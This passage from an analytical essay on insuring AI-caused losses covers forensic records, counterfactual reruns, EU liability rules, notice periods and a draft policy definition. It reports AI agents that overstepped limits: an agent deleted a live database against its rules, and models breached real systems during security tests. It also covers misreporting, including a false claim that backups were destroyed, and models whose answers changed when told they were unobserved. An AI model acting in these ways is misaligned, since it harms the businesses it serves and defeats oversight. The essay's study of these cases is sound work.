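Leung and colleagues published a framework in June 2026 for proving losses of this kind. It distinguishes reconstructing an event from reconstructing the state of a system. At PocketOS, the event is that Railway received a delete command with a valid token and carried it out. The state includes the instructions, model version, permissions and retrieved text the agent was working with at that moment. Railway's logs alone might establish the event, but they could not show whether the rule against destructive commands was still in the model's context when it sent the command.

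The framework groups the necessary records into seven families. The right-hand column applies them to PocketOS.

| Family of records | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Instructions and policies | Whether the rules against destructive commands were active |
| Inputs and context | What the agent had read before it looked for a token |
| Model and vendor | Which versions of Claude and Cursor were running |
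| Tools and identity | Which token the agent used and what that token allowed |
| Human decisions | Whether anybody approved the deletion or switched off a check |
| Outputs and actions | The exact command and Railway's response |
| Losses and claims | How long the disruption lasted and what it cost |

The framework's "material contribution" test requires the policyholder's own AI system to be a substantial cause of the loss. A loss caused by both human and AI error can qualify. AI used only by an outside attacker does not count, but the loss qualifies if the policyholder's own agent reads and follows instructions that an attacker planted in a document.

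This boundary is clearer than most causal phrases in AI exclusions, because it depends on whose system processed the malicious input. It would still leave some disputes. Suppose a deepfake caller persuades a finance clerk to pay a false invoice, and the clerk tells the company's AI agent to send the money. The agent has made the payment without processing the deepfake.

Leung and colleagues score each loss from 0 to 3 on whether the system had an enforceable control boundary (C), whether the evidence is enough to reconstruct what happened (E), and whether insurance is likely to cover the loss (R). They give the PocketOS loss C0 because written rules don't count as a boundary if the agent can still reach the forbidden system. It gets E2 because the surviving records could probably establish the sequence of events, though perhaps not to the standard a claim requires. It gets R1 because several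 ordinary policies might cover it, but nobody has reported a claim that would confirm this.

The evidence score of 2 looks slightly generous because public accounts disagree about whether the backups survived. The paper treats them as lost in the same command, while Railway insists that they only looked unavailable.

The paper regards a risk as properly insured only if the loss scores at least 2 on every point, and a zero for control makes the loss "unbounded" whatever its other scores. Underwriters may find this standard useful when deciding whom to insure, but it would be harsh as a condition of cover, because PocketOS would lose its insurance for the kind of accident it most needed to insure. The paper acknowledges that insurance often covers careless people without requiring technical controls, but argues that agents act faster and can do more damage at once. It does not test the scores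 against real claims.

The framework also treats human approval as only a partial control, citing Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve most permission requests and pay less attention as the requests increase. The food distributor's shift manager, who approved a disposal list without reading it, behaved much like those users.

### Running the task again

Even complete records describe only one run of the system. To find out how much difference the model made, an investigator can repeat the task with one element changed and see whether the harmful output still occurs, a method called a counterfactual rerun. The investigator rebuilds the recorded state in an isolated copy with dummy data, runs the unchanged task many times, then swaps the model, prompt, tool or permission and runs it again. A single rerun proves little because language models generate text partly at random,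 so the same agent may delete the database on one run and stop for human help on the next.

Anthropic (2026) used this method after several of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Its researchers restarted one model from chosen points in the record and edited the text it read. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it read was a reminder of the task's limits, in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. If other agents behave similarly, a rule given at the start of a long session is much weaker protection than the same rule given just before a deletion.

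The company also built a simulation of one incident and ran different models in it. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

An investigator can turn two such rates into an excess share, which is the part of the risk that disappears when the reference replaces the original. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 6% of runs with the model as deployed, and in 2% with a reference model that the insurer and policyholder agreed on in the contract:

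- (6% − 2%) / 6% = 67%

The same calculation with Anthropic's two rates gives about 63%. The share exceeds 50% whenever the deployed model is more than twice as likely as the reference to do the harm. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a rough threshold in claims that a drug or chemical caused an illness, so lawyers are likely to propose it for AI too.

### What a 67% share depends on

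The calculation assumes that the copy behaves like the original system, that only the model differs between the two sets of runs, and that the investigator counts harm the same way in both. The result also depends heavily on the reference model. The share would be only 17% with a reference model that deletes the database in 5% of runs, and 100% with one that never deletes it. After a loss, each side will favour the reference that suits it, so the policy should name one in advance, such as the previous version of the same model.

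The number of runs also affects how precisely the excess share can be estimated. In every row of the table, the measured rates are 6% and 2%, and the last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess share.

| Runs of each model | Deletions, deployed model | Deletions, reference model | Range for the excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 | Below zero to 93% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 45% to 80% |
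| 10,000 | 600 | 200 | 61% to 72% |

With 100 runs of each model, the investigator cannot rule out that the reference model is more dangerous. At these rates, the investigator needs a little over 1,500 runs of each before the whole range lies above 50%. That is feasible for a short task, but some runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than a day.

Even a precise share measures risk and cannot establish what caused a particular loss. If 300 companies lost databases in this way, about 100 would have lost them with the reference model as well, but no one can tell from the two rates whether a particular company is among those 100.

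The excess share is a better measure than the probability that the reference would have avoided the loss, because it subtracts the risk that would have existed anyway. The reference deletes the database in 2% of runs, so a party that wants to blame the model could argue that the reference would have avoided this loss with a probability of 98%. But the deployed model deletes the database in only 6% of runs, so running it a second time would have avoided the loss with a probability of 94%. When a system behaves partly at random, almost any change passes the but-for test, and so does rerunning the same system unchanged. A contract could provide that an AI system counts as a cause if the excess share is above 50% over a stated number of runs. That threshold would be arbitrary, but an expert could apply it.

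An excess share cannot be used to divide a loss between several causes. Suppose the investigator also tests two other changes to the same agent:

| Element changed | Runs that still delete the database | Excess share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model in place of the deployed one | 2% | 67% |
| Rule repeated before every command | 3% | 50% |
| Token that cannot delete data | 0% | 100% |

The shares add up to 217% because several changes could each have prevented the same deletion. The Miami jury's percentages for Tesla and its driver added up to 100% because the jury was dividing blame.

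### Where a rerun can mislead

The result can also depend on where the rerun starts. If the investigator restarts just before the deletion, the agent has already found the token and may continue what it was doing. Anthropic warns that some misbehaviour in its reruns may have been a continuation of earlier misbehaviour. Starting from the beginning avoids this, but most runs may then never reach a similar situation.

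One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack in the original incident once it recognised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on. An expert who had only the reruns would have wrongly concluded that the model probably never stopped in the incident. Even so, the reruns may well have accurately reflected the model's usual behaviour.

Models may also behave differently in a copy of a system than in the real one. In the simulated version of the incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after generating text that correctly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% figure implies for real systems. An insurer's expert who rebuilds a customer's network with dummy data would have the same problem.

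Finally, the model has to be available. Anthropic could rerun its own models, including one it had never released, but a developer may have retired the version a policyholder used. Leung and colleagues think a fixed record of the version, settings, prompts and tool calls is enough for most claims. If the model's behaviour is itself in dispute, they suggest the vendor may have to preserve the version or provide controlled access to it. The policyholder would need to negotiate that before the loss.

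Reruns will be too expensive for small claims. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, and suggest that they approve technical specialists in advance. For a claim of a few thousand pounds, the contract would need a simpler rule, such as treating the system that issued the destructive command as the cause.

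### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing". An insurer with an AI exclusion would find such a document useful for denying a claim.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it sent the command. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and it may not describe the process that led to the deletion. Investigators can check parts of it against other records. The log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first, and the project's settings would show whether the rules existed, but no log can confirm that the agent "guessed".

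The Replit agent wrongly reported to Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged this claim.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own models. In July 2026 it reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims "about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had paused the record of one incident at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model said it might be in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it said so and they asked why it was continuing, it retracted this in 56% of cases.

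Investigators can still use an agent's explanation to decide which logs to examine first. But that explanation alone should not be enough for an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, or for a policyholder to prove a claim under a specialist AI policy.

### Who loses when the records are missing

If there are no records of what the model did, the party with the burden of proof normally loses. That party is the insurer when it relies on an exclusion, and the policyholder when it claims under a specialist AI policy. Someone suing an AI company also has the burden of proof, usually with even less access to the evidence.

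The European Union has eased that burden for some claimants. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

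Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it gives the claimant several presumptions. The defendant may rebut any of them.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
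| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A company that withholds its logs therefore faces a presumption that its product was defective, but not that the defect caused the loss. For causation, the claimant has to use one of the last two rows. The fifth row could help many people harmed by AI, because the Directive mentions technical complexity as a reason proof may be too difficult. A company that never kept logs may escape the presumption in the first row, because Article 9 applies to evidence the defendant has and the company may have nothing to disclose.

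None of this would help a company like PocketOS, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A parent whose AI agent wiped the family photographs could use Article 10.

The European Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have helped businesses as well, by letting a court presume under certain conditions that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

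Businesses therefore have to arrange access to evidence by contract. A logging condition in an insurance policy could contain four terms:

- For every action that can delete data, move money or publish something, the policyholder records the model version, instructions, retrieved text, tool calls, permissions and approvals.
- An independent host keeps a copy that neither the agent nor the parties can alter.
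- The policyholder's contracts with its AI vendors oblige them to preserve their own records after an incident and hand them over.
- If a record is missing, the expert presumes that it would have counted against the party responsible for keeping it, unless that party has a good explanation.

The second term matters because an agent that deletes a storage volume will also delete any logs in it. This term would also prevent a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash recording. The fourth term is fairer than refusing every claim with incomplete logs. If everyone agrees which command destroyed the data, the policyholder should not lose its cover over a missing approval record.

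These logs may contain a lot of personal information, and European privacy law limits how long companies can keep it. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only the records needed to reconstruct what happened, replacing names with codes, and basing the retention period on the deadlines for notifying insurers and bringing lawsuits. Those deadlines need to allow for losses that go unnoticed at first.

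### A false tip, found two months later

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). The website's records listed the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

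Anthropic took more than two months to find out that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police had not known about it until then.

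The tip seems to have cost nobody anything. But suppose it had sent detectives on an expensive search, and the city had an insurance policy that required notice within 60 days of the event. The deadline would have passed on 16 September, three weeks before the police learned that an AI model was involved. The notice period should therefore start when the policyholder learns of the AI model's involvement.

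The policy also has to define when a loss is discovered. The tip was in the website's records from the first day, so an insurer could argue that the police should have found it in July. The Product Liability Directive allows the same argument, because its three-year limit for bringing a claim runs from when the claimant knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A clearer rule for an insurance policy would start the period when a named manager actually learns of the loss and has reason to think an AI system was involved. The insurer could also set a longer final limit so that its exposure eventually ends. The Directive's final limit is ten years for most claims.

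Even a company that is looking for incidents can take much longer than 81 days to find them. One of the intrusions during Anthropic's security tests happened in January 2026, but the company missed it when it first searched about 141,000 records of test runs, and found it only in August. A policyholder that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine in either case. The logging condition should therefore require the policyholder to keep its logs at least until the final deadline for giving notice.

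## Six losses tested against the competing wordings, and a draft definition

The wordings examined so far come from cases with very different facts, which makes it hard to tell how much the words themselves matter. Applying them all to the same losses makes the comparison easier. These six are invented:

1. A software company's agent, working overnight with nobody watching, deletes a hotel chain's booking database while fixing an unrelated fault. Its instructions forbade changes to live data, but its access token allowed them. The loss is $2 million.
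2. A vision model passes cracked brake levers from a worn press, and no inspector watches it. The levers snap months later, and injured riders claim $8 million.
3. A fraudster uses a live deepfake of a finance director to persuade an employee to wire $25 million. The employee had ignored an email making the same request. The company's AI note-taker joined the call and wrote the minutes.
4. A pension company's chatbot, built on a language model, wrongly tells a customer that he can withdraw a lump sum tax-free. He does so three weeks later and owes $40,000 in tax.
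5. An update makes a widely used language model misread invoices, so 3,000 firms overpay their suppliers by $200,000 each, or $600 million in all. At 2,000 of the firms the payments go out automatically. At the other 1,000, a clerk has to approve them and does.
6. A state group spreads malware that wipes computers at hundreds of American companies, at a cost of $900 million. The group wrote part of the code with a language model and could have written it by hand in a few more weeks.

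The tests also need fixed versions:

- Proximate cause: an English court would treat an AI system as a proximate cause.
- "Arising out of": the loss arises out of generative AI as ISO defines it, on a but-for reading.
- "Any actual or alleged use": the loss falls within Berkley's exclusion, with its wide definition of AI.
- Time window: an AI system dealt with the person, property or payment concerned in the 24 hours before the loss.
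- Partly caused while acting on its own: an AI system was at least part of the cause, in a mode that nobody was controlling or needed to monitor.
- Parametric threshold: a named model's error rate on an independent tester's tasks rises by at least five percentage points after an update. In loss 5 it rises from 2% to 9%.
- Official certification: the US Treasury Secretary certifies the event under TRIA.

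Some of these wordings come from policies that would never cover all six losses, but the table shows only whether each loss would meet each wording's test.

| Test | 1. Database | 2. Brake levers | 3. Deepfake | 4. Chatbot | 5. Update | 6. Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Arising out of" | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
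| "Any actual or alleged use" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Time window | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Varies |
| Partly caused while acting on its own | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For 2,000 firms | No |
| Parametric threshold | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Official certification | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

No two rows are the same, and the tests give different results for every loss. Berkley's wording is the most predictable, but only because almost everything meets it.

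### The surprising results

The deepfake loss meets three of the tests. It would probably fail a proximate cause test, because a court would treat the fraud as the cause and the AI system as the fraudster's tool. It meets "arising out of" because the employee had ignored the email, so the loss would not have happened without the deepfake. Berkley's wording is also met, since it applies to AI use "by any person or entity", including a criminal. The loss meets the time window test only because of the note-taker, which had nothing to do with the loss. NHTSA reduces this problem for cars by also requiring the vehicle to have hit something or to have contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's crash.

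The result could be expensive for a company that relies on a crime policy to cover fraud. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that cyber insurers still cover deepfake fraud, but that insurers are adding sweeping AI exclusions to crime policies, among other policies.

The "arising out of" result for the deepfake may also depend on the state. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, names generative AI without mentioning its use, its output or its defects. Courts have faced a similar problem with homeowners' policies that exclude claims "arising out of" other premises the policyholder owns. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2011) held that such an exclusion applied to claims about the quality or condition of the premises, and to claims based merely on owning them. The majority in the New York Court of Appeals' *Maroney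 v. New York Central Mutual Fire Insurance Company* (2005) held that the phrase also included use of the premises. The deepfake software worked perfectly, so a policyholder in Ohio could argue that the loss arose from a criminal's use of AI and not from the AI itself. That argument would be much harder to make in New York.

The brake-lever case produces a different split among the tests. The worn press and the failed inspection resemble the defective equipment and the carelessness in *Wayne Tank*, so an English court might find either one or two proximate causes. The case fails the time-window test because the inspection took place months before the injuries. It still meets the test of whether the AI partly caused the loss while acting on its own, because nobody was watching the model as it worked.

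An insurer using the ISO wording would first have to show that the vision model was generative. It might cite the Third Circuit's asbestos case, *General Refractories Company v. First State Insurance Co* (2017), in which any ambiguity in the word "asbestos" didn't matter because the injuries would not have happened without the raw mineral. But if "generative artificial intelligence" has its narrower meaning, the brake-lever factory has none to which the insurer could apply a but-for test.

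Loss 5 shows the problem with making the result depend on supervision. The same model makes the same mistake at every firm, but the test of acting on its own includes $400 million of the damage and excludes the $200 million where clerks supervised the model. The parametric test treats all the firms alike but creates basis risk. With a fixed payment of $150,000, each firm would be $50,000 short, while a buyer that noticed the error in time would receive $150,000 despite losing nothing.

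For the malware, the result of the but-for test depends on how one describes the loss. Without the language model, the companies would have suffered much the same attack a few weeks later, so AI arguably changed only the date. The answer could differ if attackers relied on AI more heavily. Trout and colleagues cite reports that Chinese state-backed attackers used Claude in 2025 to carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations in an espionage campaign without human intervention. The malware in loss 6 spreads without human control, but it is ordinary code, not an AI system. The time window gives different answers for different victims, depending on whether an AI system had used the wiped computers that day.

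Certification gives the least information about AI's role. The first five losses, including the $600 million one, fail the coercion requirement listed in IRMI's *Certified Act of Terrorism*. The malware might qualify, depending on the attackers' purpose, but their use of AI to write it would not affect the Secretary's decision.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below is meant to avoid these results. It defines an "AI-caused loss" for a contract between one company and its insurer. It is only an illustration, and nobody has used it in a policy.

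> 1. System. An AI system is a system that the policyholder runs in its business and that is listed in the schedule. It includes the model, any later versions, and the system's instructions, settings and permissions. It does not include other software or equipment that it connects to.

The list replaces a general definition of AI, so nobody has to decide whether a vision model is "generative". When a loss comes from several models interacting, Leung and colleagues assess the whole deployment, and a schedule can list the deployment as one system.

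> 2. Failure. An AI system fails if it does something its written instructions forbid, produces false information or acts on it, or misses something that the schedule requires it to detect. Information is false if it is factually incorrect, regardless of what information the system received.

This clause excludes most trivial involvement. For example, the note-taker on the deepfake call was involved but did not fail. Under the last sentence, the food distributor's agent counts as having failed, because the food on its list had not expired.

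> 3. Cause. A failure causes a loss if the loss would probably not have happened without it. If several failures combined to produce the loss, each is a cause, even if the others would have been enough.

The second sentence deals with the twenty people pushing the bus, and with three models that all accept the same wrong dates. The clause doesn't use an adjective such as "substantial" because clause 2 already excludes systems that worked properly. The expert compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had not failed, and often won't need to rerun the system to do so.

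> **4. People and outsiders.** A person who approves or relies on an output breaks the chain of causation if they know that it is wrong, but not otherwise. An outsider's attack counts if it works by making the AI system fail, but AI that only an outsider uses does not count. The schedule states whether the policy covers suicide and violent crime, and up to what limit.

The rule on outsiders is similar to the boundary that Leung and colleagues propose. The draft's last sentence leaves less for a court to decide. According to SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, the questions courts will probably face in AI insurance disputes include whether suicide breaks the chain of causation.

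> 5. Share. The AI share of a loss is 100%, or 50% if the loss would probably not have happened without an outside failure. An outside failure is a breach of a law, contract or written specification by a person or product outside the AI system. Approving or relying on an output under clause 4 is not an outside failure.

Britain deals with mixed causes more flexibly. When an injured person is partly to blame for a self-driving car accident, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. A court can then compare that fault with the injured person's and reduce the damages by any percentage it thinks fair. An insurance contract could copy this legal fiction, but two arbitrators might choose 20% and 60% on the same facts. Both sides would know a fixed 50% in advance, though that is its only real advantage.

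> 6. Records. For every action that deletes data, moves money, releases goods or advises a customer, the policyholder keeps a record of the model version, instructions, text the system read, tool calls, permissions and approvals. An independent host keeps a copy until the last date for giving notice of a loss.

These records should let an expert answer the five questions Leung and colleagues set for such evidence: what state the system was in, what inputs shaped its behaviour, what controls applied, what it did, and how that caused the loss. The company needs a copy of the text the system read because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a web page that misled an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

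> 7. Decision. The policyholder gives notice within 60 days after a named manager learns of the loss and has reason to think an AI system was involved, and no later than three years after the loss. The expert named in the schedule applies clauses 1 to 5 within 60 days of receiving the records. For claims under $50,000, the expert uses only the system's log. If the expert misses the deadline, either side may go to court, where the ordinary burden of proof applies.
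>
> 8. Missing records. If a record is missing, the expert presumes that it would have counted against the party responsible for keeping it, unless that party has a good explanation.

### The six losses under the draft

| Loss | AI-caused? | AI share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Database | Yes | 100% | $2 million |
| 2. Brake levers | Yes | 50% | $4 million |
| 3. Deepfake | No | None | $0 |
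| 4. Chatbot | Yes | 100% | $40,000 |
| 5. Update | Yes | 100% | $600 million |
| 6. Malware | No | None | $0 |

The overbroad token does not reduce the share of the database loss that counts, because permissions are part of the AI system. Half of the brake lever loss counts because the press, which is outside the system, made parts that did not meet their specification. All 3,000 firms in loss 5 now get the same answer, because the clerks did not know the amounts were wrong. Half of the distributor's food loss, or £1 million, would also count if the faulty date tool breached its specification.

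Small changes to the facts still produce awkward results. Suppose the company in loss 3 had listed a fraud filter in its schedule and required it to detect deepfakes. Missing the deepfake would then count as a failure of the filter. The fraud would count as an outside failure, so $12.5 million of the loss would be AI-caused, even though the call and the employee's mistake would be unchanged.

The draft also handles bad advice poorly when the advice contains no false statement. If the pension company's chatbot had described the tax correctly and urged the customer to withdraw everything anyway, it would not have failed under clause 2 unless its instructions forbade such advice. The same gap would exclude much of what the families suing chatbot companies complain about. A drafter could add "unreasonable advice" to the list of failures, but the expert would then have to decide what a reasonable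 adviser would have written.

The definition works for Loss 5, but the insurer may not be able to afford the claims. A specialist insurer covering 300 of the 3,000 firms would owe $60 million because of one update. For this reason, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream models for now. To apply that exclusion, somebody has to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the customer's own setup. They suggest rerunning the prompts on the model without the customer's software around it, and checking the instructions, retrieved documents and any extra training data. They think few claims would be large enough to justify this work. A $200,000 claim probably would not be, but insurers could spread the cost of one investigation across all 3,000 claims if the firms' systems were similar enough.

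### How the words change with the purpose

The same definition would not work unchanged in an exclusion, a specialist AI policy and a backstop.

| Part of the draft | Exclusion | Trigger in an AI policy | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Systems in the schedule | Systems in the schedule, plus new ones for their first 30 days | Any model on a public list, whoever runs it |
| Proof | Insurer proves failure and cause | Policyholder proves that the system took the last automated step before the loss, and the insurer must then disprove failure or cause | Official finds the same fault in a sample of claims |
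| Mixed causes | Removes the AI share | Pays the AI share | Counts the AI share towards the threshold |
| No decision in time | Loss stays covered | Insurer pays half while the dispute continues | Event does not qualify |

If the brake-lever factory had a liability policy with the first version and an AI policy with the second, each insurer would pay $4 million. If the liability insurer had used wording as broad as Berkley's, it would pay nothing, and the factory would bear $4 million itself. The two versions are useful only if the factory's broker can get both insurers to accept them.

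Courts may read the same words differently in two policies. IRMI notes that courts in at least one jurisdiction read "arising out of" broadly or narrowly depending on whether it appears in a grant of cover or an exclusion. Both policies should therefore state that the definition has the same meaning in each, though this would not bind a court that refused to enforce the exclusion. If the distributor's warehouse were in California and the date tool were the predominant cause, the property insurer might owe the whole loss. The AI policy would then also need a term preventing the distributor from collecting the AI share twice.

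A backstop also needs a clause that defines an event. Suppose the government pays once the losses from one event exceed $500 million. Loss 5 qualifies if the update counts as one event, but not if each firm's loss is a separate event of $200,000. Trout and colleagues mention that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies name the factor that unites the losses, such as one bad dataset behind many similar errors. A suitable clause for the backstop would be: "Losses caused by the same fault in the same model version are one event."

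The official also needs a procedure. PropertyCasualty360's *New Federal Terrorism Insurance Law Will Not End Disputes Over Coverage* (2002) pointed out that TRIA, as enacted, had criteria for certification but did not outline the process. An AI version could require the official to decide within a year of the fault's discovery, using a random sample of claims large enough to estimate the total AI share.

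### The insurer's lawyer

An insurer's lawyer would object that insurers already win cases with short, broad wording. Practice Fusion, a software company, sought cover for a $118 million settlement with the US Justice Department over alerts it had provided under contracts with other companies. Its policy excluded claims "arising out of, based upon or attributable to" its professional services. A California appeal court ruled for the insurers in 2024, according to The D&O Diary's *Professional Services Exclusion Bars D&O Coverage for $118 Million DOJ Settlement* (2024). In a New York State case, a worker blamed his injury on a defective trailer lift, but the court held that an exclusion applied because he was unloading the trailer at the time. It held that the general nature of the operation mattered more than the precise cause of the accident.

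The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that the ISO forms could exclude even claims tangentially related to generative AI. An insurer that wants only to exclude AI risk has a persuasive objection to the draft, because it would lose that breadth and give the policyholder several more things to dispute, including what the instructions forbade and whether the press met its specification. An insurer that also sells AI cover has less reason to like broad wording, because an American court would interpret the same words broadly in its customers' favour.

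The schedule is easier to criticize. If an employee uses an unlisted chatbot, the ordinary policy would cover the resulting loss under the exclusion version, which brings back silent AI. The insurer could exclude unlisted systems too, but it would then need a general definition of AI to identify them. Separate schedules would also make it harder for a reinsurer to add up its exposure across thousands of policies. By contrast, all three ISO forms use one definition. Big "I" reports that Verisk based it on definitions from government sources and insurance regulators.

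Clause 4 may also encourage carelessness. A company whose clerks never read what they approve would recover as much as one whose clerks check every invoice but miss a subtle error. An insurer could reduce the payment by, say, 20% if, according to the approval log, nobody had opened the document. Companies would then still have some reason to check, and the change would not reopen the argument about intervening acts.

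The lawyer would trust the records least of all. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that once good records affect insurance terms, companies have a reason to keep only the favourable ones. The independent host prevents later deletion but can't supply records the company never sent. The insurer would probably want to audit the logs before any loss.

### The policyholder's lawyer

Lawyers for policyholders complain that nobody can apply the existing definitions. Writing about Berkley's exclusion, National Law Review observed that the brokers who sell policies, the risk managers who buy them, and the claims handlers and judges who interpret them are not AI engineers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* questions whether even the insurer knows which systems an AI definition includes. A schedule mostly resolves that complaint, because a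 risk manager can read a list. Applying the rest of the draft still requires an engineer, and a small company might not discover until after a loss that its written instructions were too vague to show a failure.

The record-keeping clause would be even harsher on a small company. Leung and colleagues accept that businesses using AI features built into ordinary office software cannot realistically keep full records, because the vendor holds them. Clause 8 would let the company explain the gap, but the company's cover would then depend on whether the expert accepted the explanation. A fairer clause would require only the records that the vendor lets customers export, at least for software that the company did not configure itself.

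A policyholder would also worry that insurers could widen the exclusion over time. Harrington, in *AI Exclusions*, imagines replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's wording, which would make the policy useless because almost every business activity now involves a computer. The draft is narrower, since it applies only when a listed system fails, but insurers would have a strong incentive to add systems to the list at each renewal. Once the list included most of a company's software, the exclusion would remove at least half the cover for many ordinary losses. An insurer that adds a system should therefore have to offer matching AI cover at a stated price or reduce the premium on the original policy.

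The last likely dispute is over the choice of expert. An insurer may appoint the same expert in hundreds of policies, while each customer will probably meet that expert only once, so the expert would have an interest in keeping the insurer's business. The parties could instead name three experts when they sign the policy and draw one at random after a loss.
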